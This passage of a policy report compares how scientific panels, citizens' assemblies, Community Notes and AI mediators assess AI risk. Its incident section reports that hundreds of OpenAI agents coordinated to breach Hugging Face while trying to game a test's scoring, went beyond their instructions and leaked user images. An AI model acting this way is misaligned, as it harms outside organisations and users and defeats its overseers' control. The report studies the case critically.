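Here μ is the overall mean rating. The rater term *i*ᵤ is higher for people who call most notes helpful. The factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when the two match. The note term *i*ₙ is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for lenient and like-minded raters.

The software infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings, without being given their politics. It searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings, with a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times heavier on the mean, rater and note terms than on the viewpoint factors, so the model explains as much of the ratings as it can by viewpoint before attributing any to a note's helpfulness.

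The opening example shows how this works. Suppose that camp A has a viewpoint of +1 and camp B of −1, that μ is 0.2, and that all raters are equally lenient, so *i*ᵤ is 0. Note 1's average rating is 0.9 in camp A and 0.1 in camp B:

0.2 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0.9

0.2 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0.1

For note 1, the solution is *i*ₙ = 0.3 and *f*ₙ = 0.4. For note 2, whose average rating is 0.65 in both camps, *i*ₙ is 0.45 and *f*ₙ is 0. Twitter published notes with an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40, so readers would see note 2 but not note 1. The size of camp A makes no difference in this simplified version. The real software estimates all the values together, and its penalties would change the exact numbers.

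Twitter used a single number to represent each person's viewpoint, because adding a second reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. One number may be too few to represent views on AI, because people who disagree about the risk of human extinction may divide differently over copyright or over releasing a model's weights.

In a survey experiment by Twitter's staff in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by the older rule, which required 84% of raters to find a note helpful. The survey covered only 38 notes, but it suggests that bridging can select more persuasive corrections than a supermajority does.

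### Acceptable but not necessarily true

Suppose that 95% of camp A and 15% of camp B accept a correct note about an AI model's ability to write malicious software. Under the same assumptions as before, the note term is 0.35, so the note stays hidden. *Community Notes* (2025) makes the same criticism, that bridging may neglect contentious claims that are verifiably true or false.

Bridging can also promote a mistake that both camps share. Specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament would probably both have endorsed a statement that AI would not reach gold level at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, and both would have been wrong. Agreement between camps therefore measures how acceptable a statement is. If the camps have different biases, their agreement is also some evidence that the statement is true, but both may still lack the same information.

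The 2022 version of the software ignored raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdict less than 66% of the time. This rule and some related ones removed about half of all raters. They are meant to exclude careless or hostile people, but they would also exclude a specialist who is often right when most others are wrong.

Even so, the notes can be very accurate. Researchers at the University of California San Diego checked a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines. Their reviewers included a virologist and an infectious-disease doctor (CIDRAP, *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*). The team judged 97% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate (ASCP, *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds*, 2024).

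A later study of health notes, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), was less favourable. It compared raters' verdicts with those of an automated checking system. Among notes that people had rated helpful, the system's verdict differed from the raters' on relevance in 11.7% of cases and on correctness in 14.0%. Some of these differences may be the system's errors, but two experts examined 89 notes it had classed as relevant but incorrect, and identified recurring mistakes. In some other notes, the cited evidence had little connection to the claim.

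Volunteers who write Community Notes also use the work of professional fact-checkers. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found links to such work in at least 5% of English notes. The share was 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among those rated not helpful. Like Wikipedia's editors, these volunteers would have fewer settled sources to draw on when assessing a newly released AI model.

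Most notes never reach the public. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that X published only 8.3% of the notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, and that Meta published about 6%. Many unpublished notes presumably deserved to fail, but the paper also cites a study in which 74% of the misleading posts that had an accurate note never displayed it. Publication is not final either, because a note can lose its helpful status as new ratings arrive (*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, 2026).

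*Fact-check?* (2026) looked at posts that users had asked to have checked, and found that the share with a published note ranged from 1.9% for sports to 5.1% for technology. Around half of the posts were accurate and probably needed no correction, but most of the inaccurate ones still had no note.

Truong and colleagues used simulated ratings to find out how many helpful notes the algorithm itself withholds. When every rater rated every note and opinion was not polarised, it withheld only 1.3% of them. When ratings were as scarce as on X, it withheld more than 40% in every scenario, even with honest raters. Coordinated raters could make this worse.

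The shortage of ratings would be easier to fix in a scientific assessment than on a social network. X receives a constant stream of notes, while an assessment might have 40 main findings. If 500 specialists each rated all 40, the software would have no missing ratings to estimate. The organisers could also publish every finding with its support in each camp, so a low bridging score would mark a finding as disputed without hiding it.

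### Statements written by AI

The methods described so far can only choose among statements that people have already written, but the AI system in the "Habermas Machine" experiment wrote new ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, asked small groups of British participants for their opinions on political questions. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings to choose a draft, then revised it after the members criticised it.

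The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together, and an online citizens' assembly with a representative British sample produced similar results.

A preference of 56% is a modest lead, and the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals. The larger problem for a technical assessment is that the system does not check facts. If everyone in a group believes the same false claim about AI, the system is likely to include it. Participants also exchange written opinions through the software instead of questioning each other, so nobody has to defend a weak argument.

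X has tried a similar procedure on a much larger scale. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. When an experienced contributor flags a post, X's AI model Grok drafts a note. Volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may then write a new version. By early May, the system had produced 19,146 versions for 10,600 posts.

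Feedback improved the notes, as raters found the final versions more helpful on average than the first drafts. But only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 9.0% of notes by humans and 14.1% of notes that AI programs wrote without this process. One reason was that collaborative notes had fewer raters, with a median of 5 compared with 23 for human notes. The posts may also have been harder to write notes for, since 76.5% had attracted no other kind of note.

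Nearly half of the volunteers' suggestions contained no verifiable claims. Grok was much more likely to adopt criticisms of sources than statements of personal values, which is reassuring if the aim is accuracy. It also means that an AI model decides which objections count, a decision the IPCC leaves to its authors and review editors.

An AI mediator that revises a text until few people object may also make it vaguer. More sceptics would accept "Some AI systems can help attackers" than a sentence that names the system and gives its success rate, but the vaguer sentence would give a government much less information. An assessment body could reduce this danger by having specialists settle the factual claims first and letting the mediator change only the explanation around them.

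## What randomly selected citizens can and cannot judge

People who take part in Polis and Community Notes volunteer, and they can vote without hearing any evidence. Mini-publics, such as citizens' assemblies, choose their members by lottery and give them evidence before they decide.

Citizens' assemblies, panels and juries are mini-publics that write recommendations. Deliberative polls are usually larger and ask participants the same survey questions before and after they deliberate. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference* (Sloman, Kupor and Yokum, 2021) describes a similar process as the ideal consensus conference, in which a representative sample hears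 the evidence, questions experts and deliberates, with surveys before and after.

### From the lottery to the vote

Belgium's foreign ministry held a citizens' panel on AI between February and April 2024, while the country chaired the Council of the EU. The ministry sent out 16,200 invitations and received 1,170 replies, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). The organisers then chose 60 members from the volunteers by stratified selection, filling quotas for language, region, age, sex, social background and other traits. They paid each member €320 and arranged childcare, as well as hotels for those who lived far away. All 60 came to the first meeting, and only three later dropped out.

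On the first weekend, members watched demonstrations of 15 AI applications and wrote down questions, which experts answered the next day. On the second, they discussed topics such as work, health and democracy in small groups with trained facilitators. On the third, experts criticised the draft, and members revised it and voted on each of its nine key messages. Nearly everyone voted for all nine.

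The lottery decides who gets an invitation, but people decide for themselves whether to accept. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) measured what this does to the sample. In 2025, the centre, part of a Swiss technical university, wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 volunteered for a four-day assembly. The volunteers were more educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right:

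| | Answered the questionnaire | Volunteered | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| University-level education | 44% | 49% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8 to 10 on a ten-point scale) | 11% | 7% | 8% |

The organisers gave under-represented groups a better chance in the final draw, which partly corrected the imbalance. But they could correct only for traits the questionnaire covered. Nine out of ten people never answered it, and the centre suspects the technical subject put some of them off.

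A group of 40 is too small to measure public opinion, even if it is chosen by a perfect lottery. If 24 of the 40 support a proposal, the 95% margin of error on that 60% is about 15 percentage points, so most of the population might be against it. Deliberative polls are better for measuring opinion. In October 2023, Meta held a Community Forum, a deliberative poll about how AI chatbots should behave, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The margin for the 393 American participants would be about 5 points if they were a true random sample, but they were not quite one because the polling firm recruited from people who had signed up to take surveys.

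### Where organisers influence the result

Organisers have the most influence when they choose the question, before anyone arrives. Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, chose AI as the panel's subject. Meta chose the countries for its forum, and participants rated a fixed list of 38 proposals. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) groups the proposals under twelve questions, such as whether a chatbot may be offensive or imitate a human. Participants could say how a chatbot should behave but not whether Meta should release one. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes the same criticism of deliberative polls in general, that people can choose only among options someone else has defined.

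The briefing also influences members. The Belgian organisers deliberately avoided opening with a lecture on AI because they thought it would set the frame for everything that followed. But the first afternoon's demonstrations of AI products also set a frame, since they may lead people to think of AI mainly as a collection of useful tools. By the end, the panel's average trust in AI had risen from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and agreement that AI threatens employment had fallen from 2.9 to 1.5. The panel's report still lists rising unemployment among the risks. The survey covered only the members, so it can't separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the discussions.

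Organisers usually choose the witnesses as well, and they have little research to guide them. *Experts and evidence* (Roberts et al., 2020) compared three Scottish citizens' juries on wind farms with nine other juries on environmental topics, and noted that it remains uncertain which kinds of evidence and expert suit a jury best. One safeguard is to have outsiders check the material. In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and non-profit organisations vetted the briefing for balance and accuracy. But some of them also appeared as experts, so they were partly checking the case for their own side.

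The Belgian members voted on whether to include each message as a whole, so a near-unanimous vote does not mean that they agreed with every sentence. One member objected to the "polluter pays" principle in the message on the environment, but the message still passed.

The Swiss assembly's 20 proposals included long-term funding for research, which would benefit the university AI centre that hosted it. There is no sign that the centre steered participants towards this proposal, and in a survey beforehand, 57% of respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Still, a host with nothing to gain would have avoided the suspicion of steering.

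### What participants learn

Meta's forum tested its participants on five questions about chatbots before and after the weekend. The briefing material contained all the answers. The averages below come from the results that Chang and colleagues give for each question:

| Correct answers | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five questions, before | 30% | 36% | 35% | 41% |
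| Average of five questions, after | 34% | 48% | 45% | 50% |
| How chatbots work, after | 37% | 49% | 47% | 37% |
| What data language models learn from, after | 27% | 41% | 21% | 24% |

Participants learned something, especially about what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate". But even after they had read the briefing, discussed it and questioned experts, fewer than half in each country could identify an accurate description of how a chatbot works. In Brazil, the share who could do so fell slightly. It would be unwise to ask such a group how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon. But people don't need to know what data a chatbot was trained on to decide whether it should have to tell users that it is a machine.

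The share of Meta's participants who thought AI had a positive impact also rose, by 4 to 9 percentage points in each country. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, a Norwegian deliberative poll with a control group, participants also became more supportive of AI after learning how governments might use it to resettle refugees, help people into work and decide on parole. With the Belgian panel, that makes three exercises in which deliberation made people more favourable towards AI. They may have lost unfounded fears, or adopted the outlook of hosts who were mostly interested in using AI. Meta's participants still saw faults in AI, since the share who agreed that chatbots copy biases from their data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States.

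A control group helps rule out other causes, such as that week's news. Meta's forum had 1,108 controls, who answered both surveys without deliberating. The comparison is imperfect because only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the control group finished the second survey. In Germany, the two groups already differed on 13 of 36 proposals before the event, though mostly by small amounts.

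Surveying participants more than twice also helps researchers separate the effect of reading from that of discussion. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Organisers surveyed participants before they received any information, after they had studied the material, and after a three-day session. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used these surveys to test a cheaper substitute, in which AI agents built from the respondents' records debated the reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed, so organisers still need to invite people.

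### How they weigh conflicting experts

*Judging Technical Claims in Democratic Deliberation* (Rountree, 2021) studied recordings and transcripts of two panels in Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, in which citizens examine an upcoming ballot measure. When experts contradicted each other, the panel members gradually agreed to judge claims by whether anyone could verify them. This rule is sensible for most ballot measures. For AI, it would favour claims about harms that have already occurred over claims about those that have not, and a warning about an unprecedented attack may be correct even though nobody can verify it yet.

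Participants may believe whichever expert they hear first or find most impressive. In an online mini-public on COVID-19 restrictions in Finland in March 2021, neither the experts' fields nor the order in which they spoke had a systematic effect on participants' views. This makes it less likely that the speaking order determined the outcome, but it doesn't show that participants picked the better argument.

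*Citizens' Perception of Deliberation in Participatory Democracy* suggests that discussion improves answers most when someone can demonstrate that one answer is better than another. A group can catch an arithmetic mistake because the person who spots it can demonstrate it to the others, but nobody can demonstrate that a 1-in-1,000 forecast is right for an event that has never happened.

Some of the Belgian members recognised the limits of what they knew. One doubited that the panel had enough information for a separate message about the economy. Another agreed with the text on human oversight but abstained because he felt he had been able to contribute so little. The panel's report also repeats an estimate that 7% of jobs will disappear, but adds that specialists have no accurate forecast. The members had no means of evaluating the figure.

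### Facts for specialists, priorities for citizens

All this supports a division of labour in which specialists answer questions about facts, causes and probabilities, while citizens decide which risks matter most, how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. A virologist knows more than a bus driver about how an AI model might help someone modify a virus, but has no better claim than the driver, who would also be at risk, to decide how many lives a new product is worth.

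Citizens have already given useful answers about which safeguards would make AI agents more acceptable to them. At the 2025 forum, 503 people in the United States and India were cautious about letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but were more open to it if the user had to approve the final action. They could answer without estimating how often agents make mistakes.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* divides the work in a similar way. Specialists would diagnose a technical incident, because the work is urgent and the details may be dangerous to share. An assembly would decide beforehand what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether they stayed within those limits. The Belgian organisers excluded technical explanations from their panel for a related reason: they said the members' expertise was "social and human, not technological".

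The main objection is that specialists cannot provide a purely factual result, because their work includes decisions about acceptable risk. Suppose that evaluators ask a model for dangerous help 300 times and it refuses every time. They can be 95% confident that it complies less than 1% of the time, but 99% confident only that it complies less than about 1.5% of the time. If the safety limit is 1.2%, the model passes at 95% confidence and fails at 99%. The evaluators' choice of confidence level therefore reflects how willing they are to clear a dangerous model by mistake, a problem that philosophers of science call inductive risk.

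Companies make many of these decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, but Landemore and Tang point out in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that these evaluators would judge risks against thresholds the companies define. They propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, as a witness that rival countries could trust.

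Citizens don't have to redo the technical work, though the objection is right about how that work is done. Evaluators can list the choices that would change the result, calculate the result under each alternative, and ask citizens which mistake would be worse. A person can judge, without computing a confidence level, that clearing a dangerous model is worse than delaying a safe one. The farmers in Nebraska similarly chose which questions the aquifer model would be used to answer and left the hydrology to scientists.

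Citizens can review only the choices that specialists disclose, and an evaluator may make a choice out of habit and never think to list it. Paying a second team to look for undisclosed choices would help, particularly if its members disagree with the original evaluators about AI.

### A worked example

Should a company be allowed to release a model that has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of aiding a mass-casualty attack?

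Specialists first have to make the question precise. Some attackers would succeed without the model, so specialists need to estimate how much the model adds to the probability of a successful attack. They also need to specify a period and what counts as an attack, such as at least one additional attack within a year of release that kills more than 1,000 people. They then have to defend their estimated range with tests of the model and knowledge of how attackers work, some of it secret. They should say whether the range reflects shared uncertainty or disagreement among them, and whether better safeguards would lower it.

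Specialists can also calculate that if such an attack would kill 10,000 people, the expected toll of the release is between 1 and 10 deaths. Even a risk this small adds up over repeated releases. Over 200 similar releases with independent risks, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, or about 2% at the low end of the range and 18% at the high end.

Deciding whether the company may release the model also requires judging what benefits would justify the expected deaths, and whether one attack that kills 10,000 people is worse than 10,000 accidents that each kill one person. The people at risk may live in countries that gain little from the model, so someone must also decide what the company owes them. Citizens can discuss these questions without knowing virology or seeing the test results.

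They can also decide how cautious to be when specialists are unsure. Suppose that a citizens' assembly accepts a risk of up to 1 in 2,000 for a model with large medical benefits. The decision still depends on which figure officials compare with the limit:

| Figure compared with the limit | Risk | May the company release the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Geometric mean of the two ends | About 1 in 3,200 | Yes |
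| Ordinary mean of the two ends | About 1 in 1,800 | No |
| High end of the range | 1 in 1,000 | No |

Here the choice between two kinds of mean decides whether the company may release the model, so specialists should not settle it among themselves. The assembly should see this table and say which row it wants officials to use.

Setting the limit is difficult because people's answers about tiny probabilities depend heavily on the wording. In the 2022 public survey, answers changed greatly when the questions used odds instead of percentages. Organisers could describe the same risk to half of the groups as 1 in 1,000 per release and to the other half as an 18% chance over 200 releases. If the two halves chose very different limits, the assembly would need to see both versions and discuss the difference before voting.

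The assembly needs weeks or months to set a rule, but a company may want an answer about a new model in days. The assembly would therefore have to set its rule before any particular model was ready, and specialists could then apply it to each new model.

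## How fast each kind of body updates, and at what cost in errors

A citizens' assembly can set a limit on acceptable risk long in advance, but the estimates that specialists compare with the limit go out of date. How old they are when someone reads them depends on how long the authors take to publish and how long readers wait for the next edition:

average age of evidence = production delay + half the interval between editions

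The production delay is the time between the day the authors stop accepting new evidence and the day they publish. On publication day, the newest evidence in the report is already that old. It keeps ageing until the next edition replaces it, so its average age over that period is the production delay plus half the time between editions.

For a panel that reports every seven years with a one-year delay, the average age of the evidence is 12 + 42 = 54 months. For an annual report with a two-month delay, it is 2 + 6 = 8 months. A brief written on demand has no regular interval, so its evidence ages until somebody revises it. If the brief takes a month to produce, its evidence is 1.5 months old on average during the first month after publication.

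The UN AI Panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of AI agents' software tasks. The last column shows how much longer those tasks would become while the evidence aged, if that trend held throughout.

| Publication | Average age of evidence | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-year cycle, one-year delay | 54 months | 210 to 11,600 times |
| Annual report, two-month delay | 8 months | 2.2 to 4 times |
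| Brief with a one-month delay, read in its first month | 1.5 months | 1.2 to 1.3 times |

Shortening the delay before publication by one month helps as much as shortening the interval between reports by two. But even with no delay, readers of an annual report will be relying on evidence that is six months old on average. The formula also assumes that all evidence ages at the same rate, although a finding about how viruses spread may stay useful for decades while a model's test score is obsolete within a year.

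### How often assessors publish

The IPCC published the physical-science volumes of its fifth and sixth assessments in September 2013 and August 2021. The cutoff for literature in the later volume was 31 January 2021, about six months before publication. With nearly eight years between volumes, the cutoff of the latest available volume is on average about four and a half years old. Special reports, such as the one on 1.5°C of warming in 2018, shorten the wait for some subjects. IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity, published its first global assessment in 2019 and plans the second for 2028. These long cycles are less of a problem for subjects in which another year of measurements seldom changes the conclusions.

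The *International AI Safety Report* comes out about once a year. The first edition had an evidence cutoff of 5 December 2024 and was published on 29 January 2025. In those eight weeks, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were striking enough for Bengio to add a note about them at the front of the report.

Bengio's team then published two shorter "key updates", one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November. The October update split the year between the two full reports into gaps of about 8.5 and 3.7 months. For readers interested in capabilities, this cut the average age of the latest publication from 6.1 months to 3.5. An update halfway through the year would have cut it to just over 3. The benefit depends on how much of the report an update covers, and neither of these replaced the whole report.

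Open platforms are not necessarily faster. Volunteers can write a Community Note within minutes, but it then has to wait for enough ratings. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas estimated in 2025 that published notes took an average of 14 days to appear, down from more than 100 days in 2022. That would be quick for a scientific panel but is slow for correcting a post. Chuai, Tian and colleagues concluded in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2024) that notes might arrive too late for the early stage, when posts spread fastest.

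### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Several bodies described the breach of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so we can compare their speed on a single event. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were responsible. It said the models had been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and called its findings preliminary. A week later, it added that the models had also used four accounts on other services.

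The AI Incident Database created its entry on 22 July. Its editor gathered the two companies' statements and press reports and worked out a probable date for the breach. A later version of the entry, *Incident 1604* (2026), has 12 reports instead of 8 and a longer timeline. Its short description still gives OpenAI's July account, and the 12 reports do not include the outside investigation that later revised that account.

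*OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the OECD's automated monitor, is dated 21 July. An AI model wrote the summary, which states without qualification that nobody stole customer data. In its disclosure five days earlier, Hugging Face had said it was still investigating whether the breach affected customers' data. The model may have taken the claim from a news article, but the summary does not mention that the question had been open.

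The two most informative accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a timeline and analysed how training may have contributed. Two employees of the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Until then, people had believed that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

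The investigators also revised the motive, concluding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. Many agents had already worked out the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject them. A government that relied on the July account would have correctly identified the company and the victim but misjudged the scale and probably the motive.

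None of these accounts had settled whether the agents copied any of OpenAI's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company. By 9 September, 14 people had answered the Metaculus question *Will it be confirmed before 2027*, and together they put the chance at 7%. This is the chance that the copying will be confirmed before 2027, not the chance that it happened, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence that could confirm it.

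The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September. The Panel drew on both companies' disclosures, the outside investigation and wider research, and contributed more interpretation than new facts. It explained how training can produce goals that conflict with human intentions, and reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar risks. It pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern.

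| Source | Date in 2026 | Days after OpenAI's disclosure | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first statement | 21 July | 0 | Updates on 28 and 29 July |
| AI Incident Database | 22 July | 1 | More reports and a longer timeline |
| OpenAI's fuller account | 26 August | 36 | Further disclosures in September |
| METR and Redwood investigation | 26 August | 36 | Two return visits before publication |
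| Metaculus question | By 9 September | At most 50 | The forecast can change at any time |
| UN AI Panel's brief | 21 September | 62 | The Panel promises revised versions |

The Panel was responsible for only part of the 62 days. The best evidence was not public for the first 36, and the Panel published 26 days after it became public. Even a panel that worked instantly could not have produced a sound brief before the end of August.

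A longer delay occurred inside OpenAI. According to the company's timeline, agents began leaving each other messages on 12 May, 70 days before the public disclosure. One internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. A legal duty to report such findings promptly might therefore have gained more time than any change to the Panel's procedures.

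The brief was already incomplete four days after publication. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed dozens of incidents affecting other organisations and said its agents had posted over 50 images from ChatGPT users online (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 28 September that the company had paused training and expected its review to take months. The disclosures did not contradict what the Panel had written about Hugging Face, but they affect how common a reader would think such behaviour is.

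The Panel had expected to revise the brief. It labelled it an "advance unedited version" and said that it would post updates at the same address, with earlier versions listed below them. It had also timed the brief for the week when world leaders gathered at the UN, and its press release shows some haste, since it prints one sentence of a member's statement twice. A fixed political date helps a panel reach its audience, but it also means that the panel publishes on that date whether or not the facts are settled.

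### Was it the right case, and the right framing?

Besides criticising the Panel's emphasis on the model over the company, Tucker and colleagues argue that the Panel presumed a new kind of risk by choosing this case and calling it a problem of "agentic" AI, when the causes were familiar failures of secure design and oversight. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, because the company gave it a fixed goal, left it no legitimate way to reach that goal and enforced its rules weakly.

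The critics also object to the Panel's language. The Panel explains that words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour, yet it compares the agents' written reasoning to a pattern in human psychology and describes some agents as willing to make sacrifices for the group. The critics regard such text as plausible output given the training data and the prompt, not as evidence of intentions. They would rather hold companies liable, which does not require accepting a contested story about catastrophe. The Panel discusses liability but stresses how hard it would be to apply to advanced AI.

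The choice of case is the easiest part to defend, because a panel that must write quickly has good reason to choose the event with the best evidence. Few AI incidents have been documented as thoroughly as this one, with accounts from both companies and an outside review of about 1,300 records of what individual agents did. But governments may then mistake the best-documented kind of failure for the most common or the most harmful.

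OpenAI's own evidence supports both sides on the framing. None of its models had ever solved any of 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Those were the company's decisions, as the critics say. The New York Times later reported that two employees had warned executives about security months earlier and been ignored.

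The claim that the system did what it was built to do is overstated. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions clearly limited agents to the intended method, and that some agents recognised the attack as outside their task before they joined it. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model. Better isolation would have stopped this attack but would not have removed the tendency to cheat. The two explanations are compatible, since a company can be negligent in both training and containing a model.

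OpenAI's support for the Panel's framing deserves little weight. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the breach mainly as a security issue and later as a case of misalignment. It had learned more by then, but the second description is also more comfortable for a company facing questions about its security. The Panel could have answered much of the criticism by listing separately what the company decided, what the agents did and what the agents wrote, so that readers who distrusted the last list could still use the other two.

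### Living reviews

The Panel's plan to replace its brief with revised versions resembles a living review, a synthesis of evidence that its authors update as new studies appear. Medical researchers used living reviews widely during the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors needed advice sooner than the usual guideline process could supply it.

Australia's national guidelines were among the fastest to update. *Weekly updates of national living evidence-based guidelines* (Tendal, Vogel and colleagues, 2021) describes how staff searched for new studies every day. When a study was relevant to a recommendation, they extracted its results, updated the analysis and judged how certain the evidence was. Panels of clinicians then discussed the recommendation, and the organisers published changes every week.

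Elliott, Synnot and colleagues (2017), in *Living systematic review*, recommend continually updating a systematic review only if its question matters for a decision, the existing evidence is uncertain and new research is likely to change the answer. A review of how often attacks on AI agents succeed would meet these conditions, unlike one on the history of chess programs.

Numbered and dated versions let readers see what changed. In November 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) advised against the drug remdesivir for hospital patients with COVID-19. In April 2022, it recommended the drug for people with milder illness who were at high risk of hospitalization. The two recommendations concerned different patients and rested on different trials, but without a record of versions, the second could look like a reversal of the first.

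A body can search for new evidence often and still decide slowly. On 16 June 2020, researchers in Britain announced that the steroid dexamethasone had cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The US National Institutes of Health recommended it nine days later. The WHO waited for an analysis that pooled seven trials and did not recommend it until 2 September, 78 days after the announcement. The result held up, so in this case the extra caution delayed good advice.

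Ivermectin, a drug against parasites, shows the opposite danger. In November 2020, researchers in Egypt posted a study that had not been peer reviewed and that reported a large benefit for COVID-19 patients. Hill, Garratt and colleagues (2021) included it in *Meta-analysis of Randomized Trials of Ivermectin to Treat SARS-CoV-2 Infection* and reported that the drug reduced deaths by 56%. The site that hosted the Egyptian study withdrew it in July 2021, after a student found signs that the data were unreliable. When Hill's team removed the suspect and weakest trials, the benefit disappeared.

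Peer review would not have been a complete defence. In May 2020, The Lancet published a peer-reviewed study suggesting that hydroxychloroquine increased deaths. The WHO paused part of a trial three days later, and the journal retracted the study on 4 June because nobody could verify the data. In both cases, the reviewers had seen summaries rather than patients' records. AI assessors have the same problem when they rely on a company's summary of an incident. The investigators' access to the agents' records was valuable for this reason.

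Constant updating also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and reviewers test for one at the usual 5% level each time an equal batch of data arrives. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated in *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data* that the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 14% after five tests and 19% after ten. Reviewers can demand stronger evidence at each test, but they then take longer to detect a real effect. In a living assessment of AI, one surprising result should therefore usually lead to a dated note before it changes a main conclusion.

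Living guidelines also need people to work on them every week. The Australian project relied on permanent evidence staff as well as volunteer clinicians from about 30 health organisations, and its updates stopped after government funding ended in 2023. The UN AI Panel's part-time members could review changes to a living assessment but could hardly run the daily searches themselves.

### Letting AI do the reading

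AI systems can take over some of this work. Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, tested a system called otto-SR that screens studies and extracts their data. They compared it with the usual method, in which two people work independently and then resolve their differences:

| Measure | otto-SR | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies correctly kept | 96.7% | 81.7% |
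| Irrelevant studies correctly rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extracted accurately | 93.1% | 79.7% |

Out of 100 relevant studies, the system would miss about 3 and the human reviewers about 18. The researchers also used it to repeat and update 12 medical reviews in two days, which they estimated would normally take about 12 person-years. The updated analyses gained a statistically significant result in two reviews and lost one in another.

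The developers tested their own system. Medical trials suit it well because they report similar things in similar ways. Evidence about AI is scattered across company announcements, test results and incident reports that use different definitions, so a system that finds nearly every drug trial may do worse on AI evidence.

Even when an AI model finds the right studies, it may describe them incorrectly. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. Some of the models drew broader conclusions than the original text in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. A typical mistake is to turn "the drug helped patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients". In an assessment of AI risk, the same mistake could turn a finding about 700 agents in one test into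 a claim about AI agents in general.

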